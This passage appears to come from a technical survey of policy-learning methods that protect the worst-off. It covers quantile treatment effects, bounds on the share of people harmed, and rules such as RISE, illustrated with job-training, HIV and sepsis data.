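Suppose ten people share the same features.

| | Three people | Seven people |
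|---|---|---|
| Outcome without treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Outcome with treatment | 10 | 18 |
| Effect | +10 | −2 |

Treating all ten people raises the mean by 1.6 and lifts the average of the worst-off 30% from 0 to 10, but it makes seven of the ten worse off. An institution that had promised not to harm the majority would treat nobody, and three people would stay at 0.

The effects alone don't show who is badly off. If the three people who gain would have had 20 without treatment and the seven who lose would have had 2, treatment would raise the first group to 30 and lower the second to 0. The effects are the same as before, but now the treatment hurts the people with the lowest outcomes. An objective based only on effects gives the same answer in both cases.

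### The quantile of individual effects

Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, treat people with the same features if the quantile of their effects Y(1) − Y(0) at a chosen level q is positive. In the table, this quantile is −2 at every level up to 0.7 and 10 above that. With q = 0.5, the median, the rule therefore withholds the treatment even though the mean effect is +1.6. Cui and Han are mainly worried about cases like this, where a few large gains make τ(x) positive while most people lose.

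The quantile of the treatment effect at level q is positive exactly when the share of people who fail to gain is below q. With q = 0.25, the institution treats only if more than three quarters of people gain, a rule Cui and Han call prudent. With q = 0.75, it treats whenever more than a quarter gain, whatever happens to everyone else, which they call negligent.

If people voted for the treatment whenever they would gain from it, the median rule (q = 0.5) would follow the majority. A lower q requires a larger majority, such as 60 to 40 for q = 0.4. Cui and Han also prove that, for continuous outcomes and unrestricted rules, the median rule gives the largest possible share of people the action that is better for them.

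Votes don't account for the size of the gains and losses. If the three people in the table gained 1,000 each and the seven lost 0.01 each, the median rule would still reject treatment. The median rule can also leave a large minority worse off. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Both the mean and the median favour treating everyone. The median protects a decision against outliers, but an institution that wants to limit harm needs a much lower q.

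### Why a perfect trial cannot settle it

Suppose that in a huge randomised trial, half the people in each arm score 0 and half score 10. The treatment may affect nobody, or it may raise half the population from 0 to 10 and lower the other half from 10 to 0. These two cases, and everything in between, produce the same data.

The trial shows the distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment, but it never shows both outcomes for the same person, because nobody is in both arms. The quantile of the effects depends on how these outcomes are paired, which a larger trial wouldn't reveal either. The earlier objectives don't depend on the pairing, since a person's outcome under a rule is just one of the two potential outcomes.

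For yes-or-no outcomes, the data hardly ever determine the share of people harmed by a change of rule. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that they do so only if, for almost everyone whose action changes, the features predict the outcome under one of the two actions with certainty.

With yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect equals the share of people helped minus the share harmed. A trial reveals this difference, so it shows whether the treatment helps more people than it harms, and a majority vote would favor the same option as the mean. But the trial doesn't show whether the treatment harms 1% or 40% of people.

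### Bounds, and a rule built on them

The data still limit the share of people a treatment could harm. For yes-or-no outcomes, let p₁ be the success rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it among people with the same features. The treatment harms a person who would succeed without it and fail with it, so the share harmed is at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. It is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative. Kallus shows that these are the tightest possible bounds without further assumptions.

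Features that predict outcomes well narrow the bounds on the share of people harmed. If both actions have a 50% success rate, up to half the population could be harmed by choosing one over the other. Now suppose a recorded feature splits people into two equal groups, one that succeeds 90% of the time under either action and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The overall rates are still 50%, but at most 10% of each group can be harmed, so the limit for the whole population falls to 10%.

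For other outcomes, Cui and Han use the Makarov bounds, which come from a counting argument. Let q = 0.25, and suppose that fewer than a quarter of people either score below a with treatment or above b without it. Everyone else has an effect of at least a − b, so the 0.25 quantile of effects can't be lower than a − b. The largest such a − b is the lower bound, and the same argument in the other direction gives the upper bound.

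In the ten-person table, nobody scores below 10 with treatment or above 20 without it, so the lower bound on the quantile of treatment effects is −10. Nobody scores above 18 with treatment, and 70% score 20 without it, so at least 70% of people lose 2 or more and the upper bound is −2. The rule therefore withholds the treatment without knowing each person's effect. In the trial where half of each arm scores 0 and the other half scores 10, the interval runs from −10 to 0.

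The interval [L, U] often contains zero, so the institution needs some way to choose. Cui and Han minimise the largest possible regret, where the worst case is taken over all the pairings that fit the data, not over groups of people. The regret could be as much as −L from treating and as much as U from withholding, so the institution treats if U is larger than −L. If the interval runs from −2 to 3, it treats, with a regret of at most 2. Treating at random with probability U/(U − L), here 60%, lowers the largest expected regret to 1.2. Under a max-min rule, the institution would treat only if L were positive, which Cui and Han consider too pessimistic.

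The regret disappears as the data grow if the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, but part of the regret bound remains at any sample size if the interval contains zero. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) gives a general method for estimating interval bounds like these from many features and learning decision rules from them.

The Makarov bounds are usually wide, so Cui and Han suggest adding an assumption. They prefer to assume that people who would do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it, for example because their underlying health affects both outcomes. This assumption narrows the interval, but the data can't confirm it. They ran simulations with 1,000 people and q = 0.25. In one scenario where the assumption was true, adding it raised the share of repetitions in which the rule made the right decision from 31.5% to 100%.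 In another where it was false, adding it lowered that share from 86% to 6.5%.

*Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) found a milder problem. It replaces the comparison between a person's two potential outcomes with one that the data can identify. When the simulations violated the assumption linking these two comparisons, estimates of a rule's quality became less accurate, but the learned rules barely changed. Comparing these results with Cui and Han's simulations suggests that the damage depends on how close the choice between treatments is.

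### Critically ill patients and job training

Cui and Han's main application concerns right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the heart. Of the 5,735 critically ill patients in the data, 2,184 had the procedure. Many doctors believed it helped, but an earlier study had found lower survival among patients who got it. The outcome is the number of days from admission to death within 30 days, and the rule uses seven features, including age, sex and estimated chance of surviving two months.

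As expected, the rule recommended the procedure more often at q = 0.75 than at 0.25 or 0.5. The median rule mostly agreed with the mean-based rule, so outliers probably weren't driving the mean. Doctors chose who got the catheter, although Cui and Han describe the data as coming from a randomised trial. The results therefore also depend on the no-confounders condition, and hidden confounding would make the bounds even wider.

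The second application uses a U.S. job training trial with data on 9,223 adults' earnings over 30 months. Again, the mean and median rules largely agreed. Cui and Han list six workers with q = 0.25, and the extra assumption changed the decision for four of them. One worker's interval ran from −7.17 to 3.69 without the assumption, so the rule did not assign training. With the assumption, the interval was 0.13 to 0.44, and the rule assigned training.

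For another worker, the interval was 3.7 to 15.12 without the assumption and −3.21 to −1.19 with it. An assumption can only remove possible values, so the second interval should lie inside the first. The estimates for individual workers must therefore contain large errors, on top of the uncertainty that the bounds are meant to express. Neither application can show that the rule harmed fewer people than the mean-based rule, because nobody observes the harm.

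### Comparing medians instead

*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) proposes treating people with features x if their median outcome is higher with treatment than without it. This rule avoids the pairing problem because both medians can be estimated from a trial.

In one example, training leaves the incomes of college graduates unchanged. For people without a degree, the average change in income is 0 without training. With training, a fifth of them gain about 22 and the rest lose about 5. The mean-optimal rule trains them because the average change with training is 0.4, but the median rule doesn't because the median change is about −4.7.

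A quantile-optimal rule that targets the median of the whole population has the same drawback as the tail average, in that one group's outcomes can change another group's treatment. In this example, the rule trains people without degrees if graduates' incomes rise by about 9, but not if they fall by about 4. Liu and Kennedy's rule gives the same result in both cases because it only compares people with the same features.

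But the two medians may belong to different people.

| Person | Without training | With training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | +9 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 9 | 6 | −3 |

A rule that maximizes the median outcome can choose a treatment that harms most people. In a group of three, if training changes A's outcome from 1 to 10, B's from 5 to 4 and C's from 9 to 6, the median rises from 5 to 6, so the rule trains all three. B and C are worse off, although the outcome at every rank improves, from 1, 5 and 9 to 4, 6 and 10. This is possible because training changes who holds each rank, with B in the middle without training and C in the middle with it.

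A rule that compares low quantiles can still harm most people. In one of Cui and Han's scenarios, outcomes have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 without treatment, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 with it. Treatment raises the 0.25 quantile from about 1.0 to 1.3, so the rule recommends treating, even though the mean effect is −1 and about 65% of people do worse. Cui and Han see this as a flaw, which it is if the aim is to avoid harm. Treating is defensible for an institution that cares about low outcomes, because the losses fall mostly on people who would otherwise have high outcomes, while the lowest outcomes improve.

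### What the features reveal about harm

Some harm shows up in the data. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the average effect among the share α of people whom a treatment affects worst, which is the tail average applied to effects. This average also depends on how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are paired, which is unknown. If outcomes are normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 in both arms, the average effect among the worst-affected tenth can be anything from 0 to −3.5.

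Kallus proves that it is never higher than the tail average of τ(X):

tail average of Y(1) − Y(0) ≤ tail average of τ(X)

As with outcomes, the left side is the lowest average effect in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population. The right side is the lowest average effect among only the subgroups that the features X can define, so it can't be lower than the left side.

If the right side is negative, some group of that size certainly loses on average, but if it is positive, such a group may or may not exist. In the ten-person table, everyone has the same features, so τ(x) is 1.6 for all of them and the bound for the worst-affected 70% is 1.6, although their true average effect is −2. If a recorded feature separated those seven people from the other three, the bound would also be −2.

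Putting an upper limit on the harm requires an assumption about how much effects vary among people with the same features. If nobody's effect is more than b below the average for people with their features, the true tail average is at most b below the tail average of τ(X). In the table, b would have to be 3.6, which nobody could learn from the data.

The estimated upper bound remains valid even with a poor model of τ(x), as long as either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model is right. An analyst with a poor model of τ(x) will pick the wrong people as the worst-affected tenth, but the average effect among them is still at least as high as in the true worst-affected tenth.

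Kallus applied this to a French trial of counselling for unemployed people, considering a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling. The switch would raise the share re-employed within six months by 1.22 percentage points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But at 90% confidence, the bound was negative for a group of about 56% of job-seekers. A policymaker looking only at the average would miss that this majority group loses from the switch.

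A negative average effect for a group of 56% of people doesn't mean that everyone in the group would be harmed, since some members may gain. The outcome is yes-or-no, so if the estimated overall average gain of 1.22 points is right, at most 49% of people could be harmed. The result also depends on the features used. With only age, high-school dropout status, African origin and residence in the Paris region, the analysis found no significant risk.

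### Putting a ceiling on harm

Jin and Egami limit harm directly, for yes-or-no outcomes. Their method keeps the chance that the rule treats a new person and harms them at or below a level the institution picks, such as 5%. For each new person, it tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm them, and it treats them only if the p-value is at or below that level. Past patients can't have been harmed by treatment if they succeeded with it or would have failed without it. The method counts the remaining patients as possible cases of harm and compares the new person with them.

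In a randomised trial, the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the outcome model is wrong. With ordinary records, it holds only approximately. The 5% limit is on the share of the whole population harmed, including people who aren't treated. A rule that treated 5% of people and harmed all of them would meet this limit, so an institution should also check how likely harm is among the people it treats.

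### Ordered outcomes

Some outcomes have an order but no natural distances, like health rated poor, fair or good. Their average depends on the numbers someone assigns to the categories. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) instead uses the probability of strict benefit, which is the chance that a person ends up in a better category with treatment than without it. This probability does not require numbers for the categories, but it depends on how outcomes with treatment are paired with outcomes without it.

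| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| With treatment | 20% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, at least 20% of people must benefit, because the share with good health rises by 20 percentage points. At most 80% can benefit, which happens if everyone with poor health moves to fair, everyone with fair health moves to good, and everyone with good health drops to poor.

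The institution decides how much a benefit is worth and how large the loss is from treating someone who doesn't benefit. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of benefit exceeds a threshold, which is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the value of the benefit. Under the minimax-regret rule, the institution treats if the midpoint of the bounds on that probability, here 50%, exceeds the threshold. It therefore treats if the benefit is worth twice the loss, which gives a threshold of one third, but not if the loss is twice the benefit, which gives two thirds.

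The method groups people who are unaffected with people who are harmed, since neither group benefits. In the table, it rates the case where 80% benefit far above the case where 20% do, even though a fifth of the population falls from good health to poor in the first case and nobody gets worse in the second.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with data on 8,319 Americans who have retirement accounts, asking whether having one through an employer improves self-rated health. The threshold is a value judgement, and raising it slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30, cut the share of people assigned to an employer account from about 80% to about 50%.

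### Three treatments and a circle

Counting who gains and who loses can fail completely when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

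| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects |

However patients' outcomes under one treatment are paired with their outcomes under another, at least half do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

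Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and compare averages, which always produces a consistent ranking. If the outcomes score 1 to 6 in order, all three options average 3.5. But the ranking then depends on the scores, which the ordinal method was meant to avoid. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that a doctor who chooses either of two treatments with equal average results meets the normal standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other one.

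An institution can also avoid the circular ranking by measuring harm only against its current practice. Its choice then depends on where it starts. A clinic that gives no treatment would switch to strong antibiotics, one that gives strong antibiotics would switch to weak ones, and one that gives weak antibiotics would stop treating.

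## What protecting the worst-off costs on average

A rule that protects the worst-off, however an analyst defines them, usually has a lower value than the mean-optimal rule. The difference is the cost of the protection. If both rules come from the same list of allowed rules, the true cost can't be negative, because the mean-optimal rule has the highest value on the list. The estimated cost can still be negative if the method meant to maximize the mean fails to find that rule.

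If nothing restricts the rule, the cost has a simple form. Where the two rules choose the same action, they have the same average outcome. Where they disagree, the protective rule loses |τ(x)|, because the mean-optimal rule has already taken the action that is better on average. So

cost = E[ |τ(X)| · 1{the rules disagree at X} ]

In the RISE example with two halves of X, RISE and the mean-optimal rule disagree everywhere and the average gains are 3 and 2, so RISE lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The two rules can disagree only where cells with the same X do better under different actions. If every cell does better with treatment, the lowest outcome is also higher with treatment. Where the average gain is close to zero, RISE barely lowers the average outcome, even when the cells have large effects in opposite directions.

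### RISE in simulations

Tan and colleagues trained each method on 8,000 simulated people, tested it on 2,000 others, and repeated this 100 times. Two of the comparison methods maximize the mean outcome. Like RISE, they use S in training but not in the decision. One uses the same kind of neural networks as RISE, and the other learns a decision tree from doubly robust scores.

On the two-halves example with binary S, RISE had a value of 13.0 (standard error 0.01) and the tree had 15.5 (0.05). Among vulnerable people, the averages were 14.0 (0.01) for RISE and 2.55 (0.02) for the tree. These figures match the true values almost exactly, which shows that each method finds its intended rule. The size of the loss in average value follows from the numbers chosen for the example.

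The network that aims at the mean did worse than the tree on the mean, with a value of 14.4 (0.05), but much better among the vulnerable, at 7.14 (0.06). It must have given the wrong action to something like 40% or 50% of people. With only two actions, every departure from the mean-optimal rule in this example is also the choice RISE would make, so a method can look fair because it learned the mean-optimal rule poorly.

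In a second simulation, S also influenced who got treated. With binary S, RISE had a value of 17.4, compared with 19.5 for the best method that aims at the mean, but the vulnerable averaged 22.1 under RISE and 14.4 under the other method. With continuous S, the values were 17.0 and 18.1. All these gaps are many times their standard errors.

The loss in average value also depends on the quantile level. With continuous S, RISE lost 1.1 against the best competitor at levels 0.1 and 0.25. At level 0.5 it lost 0.3 and matched the network that optimizes the mean. But at that level it no longer protected any particular group, and the vulnerable did about equally well under every method. In a simulation where S had no effect on outcomes, all the methods had nearly the same value.

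### RISE on real data

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to three real datasets, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing.

- The job-training data cover 445 people in a randomised trial. S is age, and the outcome is the logarithm of earnings in 1978 plus one dollar.
- The HIV data cover 1,046 patients randomly assigned to one of two drug combinations. S is the initial count of CD8 immune cells, and the outcome is the CD4 count after about 96 weeks.
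- The sepsis data come from the hospital records of 6,539 patients. The decision is whether to give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, in the first 24 hours.

The objective in the table is the low-end outcome that RISE maximises. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Measure | RISE | Tree aiming at the mean | Network aiming at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | Everyone | 6.42 (0.04) | 6.43 (0.03) | 6.37 (0.05) |
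| | Vulnerable | 6.42 (0.06) | 6.40 (0.05) | 6.37 (0.07) |
| | Objective | 5.43 (0.04) | 5.03 (0.04) | 5.22 (0.04) |
| HIV | Everyone | 351.8 (1.88) | 357.1 (1.55) | 355.9 (1.95) |
| | Vulnerable | 363.1 (2.19) | 352.7 (2.61) | 359.1 (2.21) |
| | Objective | 351.5 (1.67) | 300.1 (0.99) | 337.5 (1.65) |
| Sepsis survival | Everyone | 0.972 (0.001) | 0.984 (0.001) | 0.966 (0.001) |
| | Vulnerable | 0.923 (0.002) | 0.875 (0.003) | 0.908 (0.002) |
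| | Objective | 0.836 (0.001) | 0.758 (0.001) | 0.803 (0.001) |

In the job-training data, the average outcome falls by 0.01 and the vulnerable gain 0.02, both well within noise. Only the objective clearly improves. It is a quantile of predicted cell averages, so it depends on the fitted outcome models, whereas the other two measures weight people's actual earnings. Earnings are on a log scale, where going from nothing to $1,000 adds 6.9 and going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds only 2.3, so the results mostly reflect who had any earnings.

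In the HIV data, RISE scores 5.3 points lower overall than the tree, a little over twice the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. Among the vulnerable, it scores 10.4 points higher, about three times the standard error. Compared with the network, RISE is 4.1 points lower overall and 4.0 points higher among the vulnerable, and both gaps could be noise. The standard errors are probably too small, since they appear to measure variation across 100 random splits of the same records and would therefore shrink with more splits even if no patients were added.

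The sepsis gaps are far larger than their standard errors. But nobody randomised the vasopressors, so Tan and colleagues score each rule by the survival that a fitted outcome model predicts under it, and the standard errors leave out any error in that model. RISE has a higher value than the network that aims at the mean, which shouldn't happen if the network found the best rule for the mean. The two methods that aim at the mean differ by 1.8 points, more than the 1.2 points by which RISE falls short of the better one. Here, the estimation method matters at least as much as the choice between the mean and the worst case.

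If the survival figures are right, RISE would raise deaths from 16 to 28 per 1,000 patients. Under the tree, 12.5% of vulnerable patients die, so they can make up at most about 13% of all patients, or total deaths would exceed 16 per 1,000. RISE therefore saves at most six vulnerable patients per 1,000 patients, and roughly three or more other patients die for each one saved. RISE also identifies the vulnerable by its own criterion, so some gain among them follows from how the group is defined.

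### The job-training trial, from the bottom up

The clearest measurements come from the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, the U.S. trial that Cui and Han also used. It randomly offered training to two thirds of applicants. Fan and colleagues learned rules that offer training when a weighted sum of education and earlier earnings passes a threshold. They learned a separate rule for each share of people counted as worst-off. The table shows average earnings over 30 months, in dollars.

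| Rule | Worst-off 25% | Worst-off 50% | Worst-off 80% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 377 | 2,981 | 8,672 | 15,241 |
| Train everyone | 451 | 3,419 | 9,522 | 16,520 |
| Best for the worst-off 25% | 531 | 3,331 | 9,146 | 15,773 |
| Best for the worst-off 30% | 525 | 3,485 | 9,451 | 16,093 |
| Best for the worst-off 80% | 467 | 3,493 | 9,662 | 16,404 |
| Best for the mean | 453 | 3,460 | 9,609 | 16,673 |

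The rule that is best for the worst-off quarter lowers the overall mean by only 5.4% compared with the mean-optimal rule. Using the mean-optimal rule instead lowers that quarter's average by 14.6%. Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want more equality should target a small share of the population, such as the worst-off 25% or 30%.

The protective rule raises the average of the lowest quarter by $78 and lowers the average of the other three quarters by about $1,230. In total, the upper three quarters lose about $47 for each dollar the lowest quarter gains. The average of the second-lowest quarter also falls, from about $6,470 to $6,130.

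Targeting the worst-off 30% instead of the worst-off 25% avoids much of this reduction in the mean. The lowest quarter loses only $6, and the overall mean rises by $320. The rule for the worst-off 80%, which trains 87% of applicants, is close to the mean-optimal rule. It gives the lowest quarter $14 more than the mean-optimal rule does and lowers the overall mean by $269.

The measured gain of $78 for the lowest quarter is uncertain. That group's average has a standard error of $47 under the protective rule and $41 under the mean-optimal one. The method also chose the protective rule using the same people, which makes its estimate too high. In the simulated version of the trial, the average overestimate with 10,000 people was $44, so perhaps half of the $78 comes from this bias. The $900 loss on the mean is more certain, because it is over twice its standard error even if the two estimates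 are independent.

For that simulated version, Fan and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the trial data. Compared with the mean-optimal rule, the rule for the worst-off quarter raised earnings at the low end of the distribution and lowered them at the high end. A rule based on the Gini objective had the same effect, but much weaker. With samples of 10,000, the learned rules assigned 55% of people to training when they targeted the worst-off 25%, 56% for the worst-off 30% and 88% for the worst-off 80%. In the real trial, the rule for the worst-off 25% assigns only 35%. Under the simulated population's best rule, average earnings in its worst-off quarter are also about twice the estimate from the real trial. The simulation is therefore a better test of the estimator than of how much protecting the worst-off lowers average earnings.

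### Why the same trial gives different costs

Fan and colleagues also let the rules use the square and cube of education, but this did little to reduce the conflict between raising the lowest quarter's average and raising the overall mean. The best average for the lowest quarter rose from $531 to $546, and the highest mean rose by $5. The rule that was best for the lowest quarter still had a mean 5.2% below the highest. Curved boundaries help only if the features separate people who need different actions, and two features may not be enough.

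Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, use the data to choose how complex the rule should be. A more complex class of rules may contain a better rule, but the best one is harder to identify from a limited sample. To balance the two, they find the best rule in each of a series of increasingly complex classes, score it on people left out of the training, and subtract a penalty for complexity. The method works for the tail average as well as the mean.

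Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, find that using the tail average leaves the assignment in the JTPA data unchanged, so it doesn't lower average welfare. In data on college attendance, the tail average moves places towards people with lower welfare. These results differ from Fan and colleagues' largely because Burgh and Melo take the tail over people's expected outcomes given their features, so someone who does badly by chance doesn't count as badly off.

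With this objective, no rule can have a higher tail average than treating exactly those whose expected gain is positive, because that rule gives each kind of person the highest expected outcome available. The objective can change the decision only if the allowed rules exclude this one, so the change in the college data must come from a restriction on the rules or from estimation error. Burgh and Melo also prove that the tail average of expected outcomes is never lower than the tail average of individual outcomes, so it can make the worst-off look better off than they are.

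A budget can create a conflict between fairness and the average outcome. Bian and colleagues studied 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, with gender as S. Without a limit, the best rule admitted everyone, which is perfectly fair in actions, so they capped admissions at 179. Under the cap, 23% of students went on to work in a startup with the mean-optimal rule and 22% with their rule. Their rule reduced the measure of unequal admission from 0.68 to 0.09 and the measure of unequal outcomes from 0.12 to 0.06. Methods that minimised only one kind of unfairness cut the second measure to 0.02, but their success rates were 15% and 16%. Halving the measure of unequal outcomes thus lowered the success rate by one percentage point, or about three students, while cutting it further to 0.02 lowered the rate by another six or seven points.

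The cost may also fall on someone other than the people the rule is meant to serve. In the same paper's data on Belgian motor insurance, the fair rule lowers the insurer's average revenue measure from −9.38 to −10.16. Customer welfare is defined as the negative of that revenue, so customers gain what the insurer loses. The premiums are partly artificial, because Bian and colleagues generated them from predicted risk and then adjusted them by gender.

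### When the features give the attribute away

If X predicts S well, a rule based on X can come close to treating people according to S, and the conflict between groups should shrink. Whether protecting the worst-off then lowers the average outcome by less depends on the objective.

In the half of the RISE example with X up to 0.5, people with S = 0 get 30 from action 1 and 11 from action −1, while people with S = 1 get 0 and 13. If the institution also records a feature that matches S for 90% of people in each group, the mean-optimal rule gives action 1 to people whose feature indicates S = 0 and action −1 to the others, and its average value rises from 15 to 19.9. RISE with the infimum still gives everyone action −1, because one in ten people whose feature indicates S = 0 would get 0 from action 1. Its average value stays at 12, so its shortfall from the mean-optimal rule grows from 3 to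 7.9.

The infimum does not depend on how many people are in each cell. With a quantile at level 0.25, a cell that makes up 10% of people with the same features no longer determines the action. The quantile rule would make the same choices as the mean-optimal rule here, so the average outcome would not fall, but the one in ten whom the feature misclassifies would lose their protection. If the feature matched S perfectly, there would be no uncertainty about S to protect against. The published RISE algorithm would still take the lowest prediction over every value of S, including values that never occur with those features, so an analyst should leave out such combinations.

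### A floor under the tail

An institution that can't accept a 5% loss can maximise the mean and require only that the low end stays above some minimum. In a method from 2023, Fang, Wang and Wang, in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, do this with a quantile:

maximise E[Y(d)] subject to: the quantile of Y(d) at level q is at least a chosen floor

The earlier example with a single feature X shows why a floor can lower the mean only slightly. In that example, treatment raises outcomes for people with low X but also spreads those outcomes out. A rule that treats people with X up to a cut-off c has a mean of 2.4 − 2.5(0.6 − c)². The table gives the 0.10 quantile as the cut-off falls.

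| Cut-off c | Quantile at level 0.10 | Mean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (mean-optimal) | −0.03 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.225 |

People at the mean-optimal cut-off gain nothing from treatment on average, so leaving a few of them untreated barely lowers the average outcome but immediately raises the quantile. Moving the cut-off further leaves out people who would gain more, so moving it three times as far lowers the average nine times as much.

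The HIV trial that Wang and colleagues used in 2018 shows the same pattern. Fang and colleagues required a lower quartile of at least 230 for the CD4 count, because the risk of serious illness rises when the count falls below 200. The estimated quartile rose from 219 under the mean-optimal rule to 232, and the mean fell from 404 to 399. Maximising the quartile instead would raise it to 263 and lower the mean to 347. Each of the first 13 points gained in the quartile lowered the mean by about 0.4 points, and each of the next 31 would lower it by about 1.7. Like the earlier estimates from this trial, these probably overstate how well each rule performs.

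A floor on a low quantile lowers the mean more when the bad tail is heavier. In a two-stage simulation with normally distributed noise, a floor of 0 on the 0.10 quantile raised that quantile from −0.71 to 0.16 and lowered the mean from 3.18 to 3.12. With skewed noise, the floor raised the quantile from −2.80 to 0.21 and lowered the mean from 3.24 to 2.91.

To find the rule, Fang and colleagues maximize the mean plus λ times the quantile minus the floor, where λ multiplies the whole difference, and adjust λ until the rule meets the floor. The multiplier λ is how much of the mean the analyst gives up for one more unit of the quantile. The rules choose actions at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the features, which makes the search easier.

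However, the algorithm sometimes finds no rule that meets the floor. With 500 people, this happened in 0.8% of simulated samples for a floor of 1.0 and in 6.7% for a floor of 1.2. In the two-stage simulations, the failure rate reached 24%. A rule can also meet the floor in the sample but miss it in the population. With skewed noise and a floor of −0.80, the estimated quantile averaged −0.74 but the true one averaged −0.85. An analyst who needs the floor to hold in the population should set it somewhat higher than required.

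Fang and colleagues suggest a level of 0.05 or 0.10 and a floor of zero or slightly above, if a positive outcome means that the patient benefits. This works if the outcome is a change from the patient's earlier condition, but a positive change doesn't show that the patient did better than they would have under the other action. The floor also ignores how far below it people fall, which a floor on the tail average would avoid.

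### Tracing the frontier

Before choosing α or a floor, an institution can learn a rule for each of several values and compare the results, as in the JTPA table. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other allowed rule does better on one measure without doing worse on another.

Optimising a weighted sum of the measures and varying the weights can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose three rules have unfairness scores of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two measures. With weights w and 1 − w, the third rule's weighted sum is always 6, and one of the others always has a sum of 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third. Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted scores. With equal weights, that larger score is 3 for the third rule and 5 for the others, so their method selects the third.

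The same problem may affect the JTPA rules. Between the rule for the worst-off 30% and the mean-optimal rule, each $1 drop in the lowest quarter's average raises the overall mean by about $8. At that rate, the lowest quarter should average $486 under the rule for the worst-off 80%, but it averages $467. A weighted sum of the overall mean and the lowest quarter's average would therefore always favor one of the other two rules. A lottery between those two can't fill the gap either, because the lowest quarter's average under the lottery is at most the weighted average of its values under the two rules. These differences are smaller than the standard errors, so the true frontier may have a different shape.

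Fang and colleagues' algorithm also maximises a weighted sum, with λ as the weight, so it can miss the best rule that meets the floor. They estimate the resulting loss in the mean at 0.03 to 0.07 in the one-stage simulations and up to 0.34 in the two-stage ones. An analyst with a short list of simple rules can avoid this by calculating both measures for every rule.

A frontier based on groups helps rule out losses that benefit no group. Suppose action a gives one group 10 and another 8, while action b gives them 4 and 5. A rule that may use S can equalize outcomes by giving the first group action a only two thirds of the time. Both groups then get 8, so the first group loses 2 and the second gains nothing. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes an approach that first finds the rules under which no group can gain without another losing, then picks the least unfair of these. In this example,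 the only such rule gives everyone action a. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) adds a cost limit to this approach, for environmental policies that aim to reduce hospital admissions.

*FairITR* (2026) instead limits who gets treated. It maximises the mean outcome while capping the difference between groups in how often they get each treatment. The institution chooses the cap, and a cap of zero requires equal treatment rates. The cap doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum outcome, so a policy can meet it and still give a group a treatment that harms that group.

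Fan and colleagues discuss a stricter safeguard for people above the tail but leave it to future work. The institution would maximise the tail average only among rules that do at least as well as a reference rule at every rank. In the JTPA trial, with training for everyone as the reference, this would exclude the rule for the worst-off quarter, because its overall mean is $747 lower than the reference's. The rules for the worst-off 30% and 80% also have lower means than the reference, so they would be excluded too.

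## When one extreme group decides the rule

In the JTPA trial, the rule for the worst-off quarter lowered the overall mean by about 5%. A max-min rule can lower the mean far more, with almost no benefit. Suppose an institution must choose the same action for two groups.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Group b | 10 | 50 |
| Lowest group | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean, if the groups are equally large | 6.05 | 26 |

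The max-min rule chooses A, so group a gains 0.1 and group b loses 40. It would still choose A if b got 5,000 under B, or if b made up 99% of the population. Group a comes last under both actions, so b's outcomes don't affect the choice. Whenever one group comes last under every allowed rule, the max-min rule is the best rule for that group. Allowing a lottery between the actions doesn't change the choice, because each extra person who gets A raises a's average slightly.

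If a got 2.0 under both actions, A and B would tie, and the institution could break the tie in b's favour. So b's 40 points depend on a difference of 0.1 in a's outcomes, which is hard to measure. If outcomes in group a have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 of its members tried each action, the estimates will rank the two actions in the wrong order for a about a quarter of the time.

### Gains and regrets instead of levels

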